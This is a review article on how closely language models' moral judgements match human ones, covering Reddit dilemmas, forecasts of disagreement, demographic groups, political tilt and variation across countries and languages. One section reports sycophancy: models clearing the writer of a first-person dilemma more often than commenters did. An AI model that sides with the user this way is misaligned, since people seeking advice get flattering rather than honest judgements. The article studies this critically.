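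The gap of 5 points on the most contested dilemmas is smaller than chance variation alone would be expected to produce. A model that matched people's underlying split exactly would still have an average gap of about 10 points, because the model's shares and the commenters' shares both vary by chance. Even if the model drew its answers from the exact split among those 32 commenters, the gap would be about 7 points. Averaging over several runs before comparing the shares could produce a gap of 5, but the description of the method doesn't mention this.

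The choice of α also made a large difference. The average gap was 8.0 points with α at 10, but 13.7 with α at 5 and 11.6 with α at 20. If the researchers chose 10 because it worked best on these dilemmas, the 8.0 figure makes the method look somewhat better than it is. A test on 300 further dilemmas from the same forum gives more convincing evidence, with the gap falling from 24 points to 11, an improvement of 54.2%.

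It is less clear that human values caused the improvement. Any prompt that makes a model's verdicts vary will move its split towards the middle, and so closer to the human split on contested dilemmas, regardless of the prompt's content. Russo and colleagues found that profiles built from the six moral foundations brought no improvement, which partly answers this objection. But six broad categories probably vary the prompt less than 60 specific values do. Profiles with the same 60 values in random proportions would be a better control.

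### Forecasting disagreement

Russo and colleagues repeatedly asked models for their own verdicts. Dillion and colleagues compared that approach, repeated sampling, with asking models directly how people's answers are spread. In one version, the model estimates the proportion of people who would choose each point on the scale. In another, it estimates the average and the standard deviation, which the researchers turn into a bell curve cut off at the ends of the scale. A hybrid averages the two results. The table gives the total variation distance from the human answers, so lower numbers are better. The survey columns pool all 32 countries.

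| Method | GPT-5, scenarios | Qwen-3-32B, scenarios | GPT-4.1, survey | Llama-3.3-70B, survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Personas | – | – | – | 0.37 |
| Average and standard deviation | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Proportions | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Hybrid | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.25 |

Repeated sampling did worst in every column, even with 500 samples per question. Newer models didn't solve the problem, as the distance fell only from 0.65 for GPT-3.5 to 0.54 for GPT-5. Asking for proportions halved the distance for GPT-5 and cut it by three quarters for GPT-4.1 on the survey. This method worked poorly for Qwen, which gave usable proportions for only 81 of the 144 scenarios.

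The comparison on the moral scenarios is somewhat unfair to repeated sampling, because its prompt asked how ethical the act was, while the proportions prompt asked how a sample of people would rate it. On the survey, however, the repeated-sampling prompt told the model to answer as one randomly selected participant, and repeated sampling still did worst. The advantage of asking for the whole spread of answers therefore doesn't depend on that difference in wording.

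GPT-5's estimates of the standard deviation had a correlation of 0.53 with the true values, so they captured only about 28% of the variation between scenarios in how much people disagreed. A forecast can score fairly well by assuming a typical amount of disagreement for every scenario, without identifying the acts that divide people most. The bell curve also can't represent a population split into two opposed camps, because it has a single peak.

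Using personas brought the spread of survey answers closer to the human spread than simply repeating the questions did, but it predicted individuals' answers poorly. Dillion and colleagues gave Llama the age, sex, country, education, work status, religion and type of home area of 16,000 real participants. Its answers correlated with theirs at 0.28. These details evidently leave out much of what makes people's views of family life differ, or the model makes poor use of them.

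The models also rated their confidence in their moral ratings. GPT-5 reported lower confidence for scenarios on which people disagreed more (a correlation of −0.44), but its confidence was almost unrelated to its error (−0.02). Low confidence from GPT-5 is therefore a better sign of disagreement among people than of error in its rating.

### Showing disagreement in an answer

A model may predict disagreement fairly well and still give advice that doesn't mention it. In the graduate school dilemma, it might predict a 60 to 40 split but always advise that refusing is wrong. Neither Dillion and colleagues nor Russo and colleagues asked models to predict the split on the Reddit dilemmas, so we don't know how accurate such a prediction would be.

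A single answer that describes both views would be more useful to these people than verdicts that vary, which wouldn't help them much. If the model gave 60 in every 100 of them the verdict "wrong" and the other 40 "acceptable", its gap would be zero, but each person would still get only one side, chosen by chance.

Russo and colleagues tested something like this by combining several value profiles into one explanation. They showed 100 people five dilemmas each, with an ordinary explanation and a combined one. People rated the combined explanations higher for reflecting several reasonable perspectives (4.46 compared with 4.11 on a seven-point scale), but preferred them overall in only 51.6% of comparisons. The paper reports that preference as statistically significant, but a lead that small could easily be chance with 500 comparisons.

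One person can also be undecided, which is different from a group being divided. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) studied both by asking models which of two patients should receive a single available kidney. They took 14 choices from an earlier study of people and put each one to each model 60 times. The patients could differ in age, in how much they drank and in how many family members depended on them, and in nine of the choices they differed in only one of these ways.

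The models mostly agreed with the human majority when patients differed only in age or only in drinking, favouring younger patients and lighter drinkers. They agreed less about dependents. Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured patients with fewer dependents, the opposite of what most people chose, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was inconsistent. GPT-4o and two DeepSeek models favoured the patient with more dependents when nothing else differed, but disagreed with people when age or drinking also differed. A model that agrees with people on each factor separately may therefore still weigh the factors against one another differently.

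The models' choices also varied much less than people's. Among people, 17.3% of answers went against the most common choice, while the models ranged from 0.2% for Llama-3.3-70B to 6.2% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The models' percentages appear to measure each model against its own most common choice, so a model with a low percentage can still disagree with most people. If they measured models against people's most common choice, Haiku's reversed preference on dependents would have given it a higher percentage.

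In another part of the study, Dickerson and colleagues added an option to express indecision, such as flipping a coin. People used it, but the models rarely did. This result is harder to attribute to repeated sampling, because a model can choose the coin in a single answer. Further training on a small number of human decisions made the models express indecision more often and brought their other choices closer to people's, but it didn't fully reproduce the human pattern of indecision. All the models in the study are now old, and the choices are far simpler than real decisions about transplants.

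### Siding with the person who asks

Russo and colleagues wrote in their preprint that when a model gave nearly everyone the same verdict on a contested dilemma, that verdict was usually "acceptable", which favours the person whose conduct is in question. The published version omits this remark, but its appendix has a more direct test.

The test used the original Reddit posts, and the models matched commenters much better when nearly all of them supported the writer than when nearly all condemned the writer. The divergence between the models' verdicts and the commenters' was 0.12 when more than 90% of commenters supported the writer and above 0.35 when more than 90% condemned the writer, on a measure that is zero for identical distributions. Unlike in Cheng and colleagues' study, the models could err in either direction.

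The difference almost disappeared when Russo and colleagues used the retold versions, with divergences of 0.12 and 0.14. They attribute the original difference to sycophancy, the tendency of models to favour the user's side. Another possible explanation is that the forum's users clear more people than they condemn, so a model trained on its posts may have learned that people who write in that style are usually cleared. The retellings removed the forum's style, and the published examples also describe the writer in the third person, as "a 17-year-old girl" or "a woman". Either change could have removed the leniency. Testing models on posts that kept the first person but dropped the forum's phrases would help to separate the two explanations.

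Not every model is lenient. Llama 2 blamed the poster in most of the dilemmas that Sachdeva and van Nuenen gave it. People who want advice usually describe their own conduct in the first person. If first-person accounts make models more lenient, the gaps that Russo and colleagues measured on third-person retellings understate how far a model's advice to a real user would differ from the forum's verdict.

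## Which groups within a country models agree with most

An average can hide large differences between groups. Suppose that half of the 100 readers who split 60 to 40 against the refusal in the graduate school dilemma are under 40. If 40% of the younger half and 80% of the older half call the refusal wrong, a model that answers "wrong" 45% of the time is 5 points from the younger readers and 35 from the older ones. To find such differences, researchers split the annotators by age, sex, income, education, ethnicity or politics and score the model against each group's answers separately. Santurkar and colleagues did this with opinion polls in OpinionQA, and others have since applied the method to moral judgements.

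A model can also score worse on agreement with a group for reasons unrelated to the group's views. The group's members may have labelled harder items than other annotators did, or they may disagree more among themselves. Chance also affects the group's reference judgements more when the group is small. The groups researchers worry about most, such as ethnic minorities and older people, are often the smallest in the pool, so chance alone can make a model's judgements look far from theirs.

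### Age and income among 100 annotators

In August 2024, Galarnyk and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and three sizes of Llama 3.1, on the 400 Social Chemistry rules with 50 labels each. Like the annotators, the models estimated what share of people would agree with each rule by choosing one of five bands. A model that matches young annotators therefore estimates public opinion as they do, but may not share their moral views.

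The researchers devised a score called the Absolute Distance Alignment Metric, or ADA-Met. It numbers the bands from 0 to 4. For each rule $i$, it takes the distance between the model's answer, $s_{l_i}$, and the most common answer in the group, $\text{mode}(s_{H_i})$:

$$\text{ADA-Met}_i = |\text{mode}(s_{H_i}) - s_{l_i}|$$

The group's score is the average distance over all the rules, so a lower score means closer agreement. For example, if parents most often guess that 75% to 90% of people agree that one should always help out one's family with money (band 3), and a model guesses 50% (band 2), the distance is 1. If two bands tie for the parents' most common guess, the metric uses the average of the two. A refusal counts as 4, the largest possible distance. The table shows which groups the models came closest to.

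| Trait | Closest group for most models | Annotators in that group | Closest group for the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 18–29 (9 models) | 26 | 30–39 (2 models) |
| Income | $75,000–100,000 (8) | 15 | Under $30,000 (3) |
| Education | Bachelor's degree (9) | 62 | No bachelor's degree (2) |
| Marital status | Never married (11) | 56 | – |
| Children | None (11) | 64 | – |
| Gender | Female (6) | 56 | Male (5) |

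Galarnyk and colleagues conclude that models tend to agree with younger, wealthier adults, but the evidence on wealth is weak. No model agreed most with the 11 annotators who earned $100,000 or more, and three agreed most with the poorest bracket. The bracket that models matched best had only 15 people. Half the pool labelled each rule, so the most common answer in that bracket was usually based on labels from seven or eight people.

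When so few people answer, the most common answer can change by chance. Suppose 60% of annotators of every age would choose "75% to 90%" for a rule, 40% would choose "over 90%", and the model chooses "75% to 90%". "Over 90%" will be the most common answer 15% of the time in a group of 25 people and 32% of the time in a group of five. The average distance from the model is therefore 0.15 for the larger group and 0.32 for the smaller one, although both groups hold the same views. If the model had chosen "over 90%" instead, the smaller group would have looked closer. The 11 annotators aged 50 or over gave only five or six answers per rule. Group size can't explain every difference between age groups, though, because the 26 youngest annotators were closer to the model than the 38 in their thirties.

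The annotators also agreed with one another slightly less than chance would predict (Krippendorff's alpha = −0.032). This is surprising because the rules range from "It is good to be patient" to "It's okay to have sex on camera". The paper doesn't say whether the calculation gives partial credit for answers in neighbouring bands. Either way, a group's most common answer may often have won by a single vote.

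The table also shows only which group had the lowest score, and the researchers don't report testing whether its lead could be due to chance. All eleven models were compared with the same annotators, so their results are not independent. If those 15 people happened to answer as a typical model does, most of the models would come closest to them. Young people are also more likely to be single and childless, so the results for age, marital status and children may all reflect the same finding.

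Changing the prompt moved the scores a lot. On the rules from Dear Abby, GPT-3.5 Turbo's distance from the whole pool fell from 1.92 to 0.69 when the prompt added a table describing the options. On the rules from r/AmItheAsshole, Llama-3.1-8B's distance rose from 0.81 to 2.45 when the prompt described the options in ordinary text. Refusals also raised some models' scores. Llama-3.1-8B refused 9 of the 100 rules from a forum for confessions, which accounts for 0.36 of its score of 0.77. A refusal adds the same distance for every group, so it doesn't affect which group a model is closest to. But rewording the prompt can move the whole score by more than a point, which might erase a small lead for one age group.

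### Volunteers from many countries

Two years earlier, for *NLPositionality*, Santy, Liang and colleagues (2023) had recruited new people to judge items from the same collection. The 612 volunteers came through LabintheWild, a website where people take part in experiments to learn about themselves. They rated the social acceptability of 300 situations, chosen partly for being controversial. On average, women rated "telling a woman what to do" as bad and men rated it as okay. Christians rated going to church as good, while people with no religion rated it as okay.

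Santy and colleagues averaged each group's ratings of each item and correlated the averages with GPT-4's answers. The correlations were highest for people who were White, college-educated or aged 20 to 30, and lower for Black, Latino and non-binary people. They found a similar pattern for the original Social Chemistry labels, and point out that the groups with the highest correlations resemble the annotators who wrote those labels.

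These groups differed greatly in size. White volunteers supplied about ten ratings per item and Latino volunteers about one. An average of ten ratings is much steadier than a single rating, and chance variation lowers a correlation. A standard correction divides the correlation by the square root of the averages' reliability, $\rho$:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{\rho}}, \qquad \rho = \frac{k\alpha}{1 + (k-1)\alpha}$$

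Here $k$ is the number of ratings per item, and $\alpha$ is the group's Krippendorff's alpha, used as a rough measure of how reliable one rating is. For Black volunteers, $k$ is 1.55 and $\alpha$ is 0.52, so $\rho$ is 0.63 and the correlation rises from 0.57 to 0.72. The last column of the table applies the formula to Santy and colleagues' figures.

| Volunteers | Ratings per item | Correlation with GPT-4 | After correction |
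|---|---|---|---|
| White | 10.3 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Asian or Asian American | 3.9 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Black | 1.6 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Latino or Hispanic | 1.0 | 0.54 | 0.71 |

With the correction, the gaps between ethnic groups nearly disappear, so differences in group size could have produced most of the apparent preference for White people. The correction is too crude to prove that GPT-4 agreed equally with everyone, because it assumes that each group's ratings were spread evenly over the items. It gives 0.85 for people aged 50 to 60 but 0.73 for those in their twenties, and an impossible value above 1 for Muslim volunteers.

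The volunteers also came from different countries, so they don't represent any one of them. About 65% of the ratings came from residents of English-speaking countries, and the ethnic groups combine people who live in different places. Santy and colleagues acknowledge that people chose whether to take part. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the study is mainly of interest for its method and as the source of the claim.

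### The liberal tilt

Kirgis looked for a political pattern in models' judgements. He asked 21 models from six companies to rate 116 of the Moral Foundations Vignettes from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong). In one authority vignette, a girl ignores her father's orders by taking the car after her curfew. In one loyalty vignette, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year. For each company and foundation, Kirgis took the $n$ vignettes about that foundation and averaged the difference between the models' rating of each one, $m_i$, and people's average rating of it, $h_i$:

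$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(m_i - h_i)$$

On average, the models judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more severely than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity less severely. The gap was largest for loyalty, where OpenAI's models gave particularly low ratings. Kirgis interprets this pattern as a liberal slant, because American liberals put more weight on care and fairness, while conservatives weigh the moral foundations more equally.

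He compares the models to the average of a sample with equal numbers of liberals, moderates and conservatives. He doesn't score them against each group separately, so the slant is an inference from the theory.

A tendency to give extreme ratings could produce part of the same pattern. Suppose people give a care violation an average of 3.0 and a loyalty violation 1.5, and a model moves every rating 40% further from the scale's midpoint of 2. Its ratings will be 3.4 and 1.3. It will look more concerned about care than people are and less concerned about loyalty, even though it exaggerated both ratings by the same proportion. Grizzard's team found such exaggeration in earlier models. Kirgis's results for harmless breaches of convention, such as refusing to replace an old rotary phone, also fit this explanation. People rated these as slightly wrong, while models from every company except Meta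 and xAI rated them at about 0. Exaggeration would not explain low ratings for violations that people judge severely. Comparing only vignettes that people rated as equally wrong would help separate the two explanations.

Kirgis claims that more capable models lie further from the human average. He used principal component analysis to place each model on a two-dimensional map that preserves as much of the variation in the ratings as possible. The recent, more capable models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were far from the human point on the map. Smaller and older models were nearer to it, as were those from Meta, DeepSeek and xAI. Differences on loyalty accounted for most of the horizontal variation.

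The claim is based on two to six models per company, and the paper applies it to "each" provider in one place but "almost all" in another. Larger models also tended to be newer, so the map can't separate the effects of size from those of changes in training. Kirgis calls the findings preliminary, partly because he used few questions. He suspects the cause is the later stages of training, in which developers adjust a model's behaviour with chosen examples and human feedback, but says his study can't show this. He also suggests that loyalty vignettes often set loyalty against honesty, which developers train models to value. If so, low loyalty ratings may reflect the models' training in honesty more than their politics.

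By contrast, *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier study, by Abdulhai and colleagues (2024), as showing that larger models match human moral and political values more closely. Both results could hold if models approach the human average up to some size and then move away from it, but neither establishes a general rule.

### Does the tilt persist in newer research?

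*PoliticsBench* (2026) had eight models play through 20 role-play scenarios and scored their answers on political traits, each out of 20. The models averaged 16.4 on liberal traits such as egalitarianism and 9.34 on conservative ones. They scored especially low on deference to authority (6.14) and attachment to tradition (7.12). Scores were very similar across models except on moral certainty, where Grok scored 17.87 and Claude 10.04.

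This result points in the same direction as Kirgis's, though the method was very different. But it compares scores on different traits, without a human group to show what an ordinary score would be. Many people would probably also score higher on egalitarianism than on deference to authority.

A model that ranks care above loyalty could simply match most people in some countries, so the ranking alone can be misleading. *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026) reports results from 1,282 members of a Norwegian web panel who answered the standard moral foundations questionnaire in 2021. On a scale from 6 to 36 for each foundation, the panel scored 5 to 7 points lower on loyalty, authority and sanctity than on care and fairness. The panel had slightly too many highly educated people, and the results may not hold in the United States. A model has a tilt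 only if it puts a larger gap between care and loyalty than people do.

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) found a similar ranking in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, using the same vignettes as Kirgis. They showed five models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, two violations at a time and asked which was worse. They split care into physical and emotional harm, which made seven principles and 21 pairings. The models judged six sets of vignettes of decreasing severity and saw each pair in both orders. When they averaged all of a model's choices, four of the five models ranked physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad. Most people in an earlier experiment had done the same.

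The ranking was much less stable within the separate sets. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity set, reversing the order of each pair changed either the ranking or how the model's choices failed to form one. In one set, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst of the seven with the pairs in one order and as the second least bad with them in the other. GPT-5.2 was the most stable, with the same result in both orders for three of its six sets. The averaged ranking matched none of the separate rankings from GPT-5.2, Gemini, DeepSeek or Grok.

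This weakens the idea that a model has a settled order of values that researchers can place on a political scale. Kirgis showed the models one vignette at a time, so the order of two options could not have affected his ratings, but he averaged over many vignettes. Wasson and colleagues had to switch off reasoning to read the models' probabilities, and models that reason first might be more consistent. In every set, people had rated the physical harms as more severe than the disloyal acts, so the models may have been responding to severity rather than the kind of violation.

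### Offensive and impolite comments

Researchers have studied group differences more thoroughly in a related task, rating how offensive or polite a text is. As with moral judgements, people can understand a comment equally well and still rate it differently. But someone can find a comment offensive without thinking it wrong to post it, so the results may not carry over to moral dilemmas.

Schäfer, Combs and colleagues (2024), in *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?*, compared GPT-4o and Claude with American annotators from the POPQUORN dataset. They used three annotators' ratings of each text, on a five-point scale, for 1,500 texts rated for offensiveness and 3,717 rated for politeness. They then used a regression to estimate how the distance between an annotator's rating and the model's varied with the annotator's traits, allowing for some annotators and texts producing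 larger distances than others.

The models' ratings were further from those of Black annotators than from those of White annotators, by about 0.2 points on offensiveness and 0.15 on politeness. On offensiveness, the distance grew by 0.01 points with each year of an annotator's age, or about 0.4 points between a 25-year-old and a 65-year-old. Because the coefficient is rounded, that difference could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6. On politeness, the models' ratings were furthest from those of people who had not finished high school, but that group supplied only 76 of the 11,151 ratings. The researchers found no clear effect of gender or occupation.

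Schäfer and colleagues call these effects small and say that the traits explain little of the distance between models and people. They also told the models to answer as people with particular traits, and found no clear default persona. Irrelevant details, such as a star sign or house number, sometimes changed the ratings more than demographic details did.

In *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs*, Alipour, Sen and colleagues (2024) examined whether such gaps appear in more than one dataset. They tested GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash on five datasets of offensive or hateful language with 219,359 human labels in total, including POPQUORN and the hate speech half of Santy and colleagues' study. When they combined each group's labels by taking a rounded average, the only difference that held in all five datasets was a lower correlation with Black annotators than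 with White ones. The table shows the results for GPT-4o mini.

| Dataset | Black share of the data | Correlation with White annotators | Correlation with Black annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators with Attitudes | 34% | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 9% | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| NLPositionality (hate speech) | 7% | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| POPQUORN | 13% | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | 4% | 0.59 | 0.45 |

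Black annotators were the smaller group in every dataset, so chance variation in their averages probably exaggerates these gaps, but it is unlikely to explain all of them. POPQUORN, for example, had fewer Asian annotators than Black annotators, yet the model's correlation with Asian annotators was higher, at 0.48.

Alipour and colleagues' second analysis avoids the problem, because it asks whether the model chose exactly the same label as each individual annotator. This happened about 60% of the time. They first predicted these matches from gender, ethnicity and dataset, then added several other factors:

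- how much a text's labels varied, which they use as a measure of its difficulty
- how offensive an annotator found texts compared with others who labelled them
- how far the annotator agreed with people of the same gender or ethnicity
- the label that the annotator gave

After these adjustments, the fit of the regression improved greatly, from 0.015 to 0.213 on a scale where 0 means that the predictors explain nothing. The gap between Black and White annotators did not shrink, as its coefficient went from −0.071 to −0.118. The gap is small, though, since a coefficient of −0.118 would lower a 60% chance of a match to about 57%.

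The researchers conclude that the other factors matter more than demographic traits. For difficulty, this is partly true by definition. If five annotators give a comment five different labels, a model's single answer can match only one of them, whoever they are. The better fit therefore shows only that demographic traits are a poor guide to whether a model will match one person on one comment, not that they are unimportant. Adjusting for how readily people take offence could also remove a real difference between groups, if one group takes offence more readily because its members have faced more abuse.

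### Which gaps recur

The evidence for a gap between models' agreement with White annotators and with Black annotators is the strongest, but only for offensive language and politeness. For moral judgements, the gap Santy and colleagues found depends heavily on group size, and Galarnyk and colleagues had too few Black annotators to measure a gap. Results for other ethnic groups vary by dataset. GPT-4o mini was closer to Hispanic annotators than to White ones in the Social Bias Inference Corpus, but closer to White annotators in the two other datasets that allowed the comparison. In Omar and colleagues' test on chatbot safety, two models failed only among Latinx annotators.

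Models were closer to younger people in Galarnyk and colleagues' forecasts and in Schäfer and colleagues' offensiveness ratings, but not in the latter's politeness ratings. Santy and colleagues' results lean the same way, but not after adjusting for the number of ratings. A modest age gap seems plausible, and a study with several hundred annotators over 60 could test it properly.

In Santy and colleagues' study, agreement with GPT-4 did not rise steadily with education. The correlation was 0.69 for people with a college or graduate school education, 0.64 for high school, 0.61 for a PhD and 0.49 for professional school, although the last two groups were again small. The evidence that models agree more with people on higher incomes comes only from Galarnyk and colleagues and depends mainly on those 15 people.

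Gender gaps in agreement with models are inconsistent across datasets and studies. Alipour and colleagues found that both models they tested were closer to women in four datasets and closer to men in the fifth. They also note that another team had found models closer to women in POPQUORN, where Schäfer and colleagues found no difference.

The political tilt appears in both ratings and role play, so it probably isn't a quirk of one questionnaire. How large it is compared with real political differences is still unclear. Comparing the models separately with the liberals, moderates and conservatives who rated the vignettes would show whether the models' ratings are close to the liberals' or less severe than those of all three groups, for example on loyalty.

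## How agreement varies across countries and languages

Most of the people in the comparisons so far were Americans or users of English-language websites. Researchers use two designs to test whether models agree equally well with people elsewhere. They can name a country in the prompt and ask, for example, how the average Nigerian would judge the writer who refuses to pay his brother's graduate school fees. Or they can translate the dilemma into Hausa, one of Nigeria's languages, and ask for a verdict without mentioning the country.

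### Naming a country or asking in its language

A prompt that names a country asks the model to predict how people there would judge, while a prompt written in Hausa asks for the model's own judgement and shows what advice a Hausa speaker would get. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (Powdthavee, 2026) makes the same distinction between what models represent about a culture and how they reason when people use its language.

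*Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (Aksoy, 2024) used the second design, giving four models a moral foundations questionnaire in eight languages, including Arabic, Farsi, Spanish and Japanese. It is hard to decide which people to compare such answers with, because languages and countries don't correspond one to one. *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity* (Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli, 2026) lists the languages that interviewers used in two international surveys. The interviewers used only Spanish in 12 countries and territories, from Mexico to Uruguay, and only Arabic in seven, from Morocco to Iraq. A model asked in Spanish gives the same answer for all 12, however much their inhabitants disagree. In Kenya, 86% of the questionnaires were in English, so a model's answer for Kenya is mostly its English answer, which is also its answer for Australia.

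The text a model learned a language from may not reflect the views of that language's speakers either. Some of it is translated from other languages, and people in some countries write far more online than people in others.

### Estimates for 48 countries

Critics often say that language models reflect the values of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies. The largest test of models' forecasts, *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, 2026), compared their estimates with the answers of 90,802 people in 48 countries.

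The participants rated statements about care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity from 1 to 5. In this newer questionnaire, equality and proportionality (the idea that rewards should match merit) replace the single foundation of fairness. PsyPost (2024) reports that it captures morality across cultures better than the old one. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*, reports that the researchers reweighted the human answers to match each country's population by age and sex. They then asked several versions of GPT, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, how the average person in each country would answer, and repeated every question ten times. They ran similar tests on Llama models and Gemini Pro.

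They measured the overall error for a country as a Euclidean distance:

$$d = \sqrt{\sum_{f=1}^{6} (m_f - h_f)^2}$$

Here $m_f$ is the model's estimate for foundation $f$ and $h_f$ is the human average. A model that is wrong by 0.5 points on purity only has a distance of 0.5, almost the same as the 0.49 for a model that is wrong by 0.2 on all six foundations. The distance doesn't show whether the estimates were too high or too low, so the researchers looked at that separately.

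The distances were largest for countries in the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. The models overestimated the moral concern of people in the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated it in Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. They tended to overestimate care and authority in Western countries and to underestimate equality and purity in most countries. GPT-4.1 was moderately accurate overall in Dillion and colleagues' survey of 32 countries, with a typical error of about half a point, but an overall error doesn't show which countries a model misjudges.

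Zewail and colleagues call this pattern stereotyping, but it could also arise if the models failed to distinguish between countries. For example, if people average 4.2 on purity in one country and 3.6 in another, a model that estimates 3.9 for both will be 0.3 too low for the first and 0.3 too high for the second, without applying a different stereotype to each. Comparing how much the models' estimates vary between countries with how much people's answers vary would help distinguish these explanations.

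The phrase "moral concern" can also mislead, because people in some countries may be more inclined to agree with survey statements, whatever the statements are about. A model that doesn't account for this tendency predicts their answers wrongly, but it doesn't necessarily portray them as less moral.

Two of the researchers' further checks strengthen the basic result. In the first, they surveyed another 4,666 people in nine non-English-speaking countries and prompted the models, both in local languages such as Arabic, Spanish and Urdu. The models still underestimated the moral values of non-Western populations. The second used a different questionnaire, about seven kinds of cooperation such as family loyalty and bravery, and found the same pattern across 63 countries.

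The people in the main sample were internet users, so they may be better educated and more globally connected than compatriots of the same age and sex. This could make the models' errors look smaller than they are. For example, if Nigerians who take online surveys care less about purity than other Nigerians do, the true national average is higher than the measured one, and the models underestimate it by more than reported.

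### One model in the languages of 92 countries

Vicario and colleagues asked whether a multilingual model expresses one moral outlook or several. They took their human answers from the World Values Survey and the European Values Study, which together cover 92 countries and territories. The language percentages they report imply samples of 1,004 people in Andorra, 1,237 in Nigeria and 1,266 in Kenya. Chance has little effect on national averages from samples of that size.

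In both surveys, respondents rate 13 acts from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable). The acts include cheating on taxes, abortion, divorce, suicide and political violence. The researchers put the same questions to GPT-4o-mini ten times in each survey language and averaged its answers. For countries surveyed in several languages, the researchers weighted the model's answers by each language's share of the country's questionnaires.

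The models' answers varied by language, but the differences did not follow language families or reliably match the views of each language's speakers. Correlations with national opinion were highest and average errors were smallest for English-speaking and Western European countries.

As with the survey of family values, some of the correlations may be lower only because people's average ratings in those countries differ little from one act to another. This can't explain why the errors were also larger outside the West.

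The model's answers also differed less between countries than people's answers did. Suppose people in one country rate divorce 7 on average and people in another rate it 3, while the model answers 6.5 in the first country's language and 5.5 in the second's. The gap shrinks from 4 points to 1, and the model is off by 0.5 for the first country and 2.5 for the second. Vicario and colleagues found this shrinkage mainly between WEIRD countries and the rest of the world. Within each group, gaps grew slightly, except between countries that share a language, which the method forces together.

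The pattern depended on the subject:

| Acts | People's answers | GPT-4o-mini's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Bribery, tax cheating, fare dodging, false benefit claims | More permissive than the model | Near-total condemnation in almost every language |
| Homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia, casual sex | Vary widely between countries | Clustered around the values typical of WEIRD countries |
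| Death penalty, suicide, prostitution | Less accepting than the model outside the West | Mixed differences for WEIRD countries |
| Political violence | Low acceptance everywhere | More accepting, and more varied than people's |

The paper's results and discussion sections contradict each other about the second row. According to the results section, the model is more restrictive than people outside the West. The discussion section attributes the gap to the model's answers clustering in the WEIRD range, where people accept these acts more, which would make the model more permissive than people outside the West. The discussion section's account fits the clustering better.

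GPT-4o-mini's answers therefore vary by language, but they don't match the opinions of each language's speakers. The researchers chose it because many people used models of its generation, and newer models may behave differently. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that many earlier or smaller models had near-zero or negative correlations with national opinion. More advanced models, with further training to follow instructions, had much higher correlations, but still agreed most with WEIRD countries.

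The studies of 48 and 92 countries recruited participants differently and asked the models for different things. Both still found that the models agreed more closely with people in the West, so a peculiarity of the online sample is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Mohammad Atari, who co-wrote the 48-country study, told Dolan that the skew probably reflects both the training text and the later process that turns a model into a chatbot. That process uses human feedback, often from Western reviewers. Neither study can show how much each contributes.

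### Models made in China

Most of the evidence for a Western lean comes from American models, and the results for Chinese ones appear to conflict. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier comparison by Liu and colleagues, in which GPT-3.5 and Gemini expressed individualist values while the Chinese models ChatGLM-2 and Ernie expressed collectivist ones. This suggests that a model takes its values from the country where its developers work. But according to Powdthavee, Haslett and colleagues found that leading models, including Chinese ones, gave answers in Mandarin that were closer to Western than to Chinese opinion. Telling a model to answer as a Chinese person made only a marginal difference.

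The human baselines explain some of this. Liu and colleagues measured the models' similarity to 30 people from Chinese universities, a sample far too small and select to represent China. But the contrast they found between American and Chinese models doesn't depend on that sample and may well be real. A Chinese model can be more collectivist than an American one and still be closer to Americans than to the Chinese public. The two comparisons also used models from different generations.

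### The Moral Machine's volunteers

In the Moral Machine, an online game, players chose which of two groups a self-driving car should spare. Awad and colleagues published the results in 2018, and researchers have since given language models the same kind of choice. The players were volunteers, and people who seek out such a game are probably younger and more interested in technology than other people in their countries.

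Ahmad and Takemoto (2025), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, compared nine preferences in models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama and Gemma families, among others, with established human preferences. These concern species, social status, age, sex, fitness, the number of lives, whether people are crossing legally, whether they are pedestrians, and whether the car has to swerve. For each preference, they calculated how much a trait changes the chance of being spared, averaged over the other traits. If players spare the younger group 70% of the time and the older group 30%, the value for age is 0.4.

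A human value pooled across countries can hide differences between them, and it leans towards the countries with the most players. Separate values for each country would solve that problem, but the players would still be self-selected. Moroccans and Canadians who choose to play an online game about driverless cars may be more alike than Moroccans and Canadians in general, so the game could understate the differences between populations.

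Jin and colleagues put similar dilemmas to models in many languages. Li, Kang and De Bie (2026) report in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* that Jin and colleagues found that agreement with people shifted systematically between languages, and Vicario and colleagues cite the study as evidence that agreement remains weak. Such shifts are hard to interpret if the format of the question affects the answer. Relabelling the options is a much smaller change than translation, yet Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' choices. They conclude that earlier findings about models' moral judgements, including their alignment with people, cannot be upheld.

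### Reading in one language, reasoning in another

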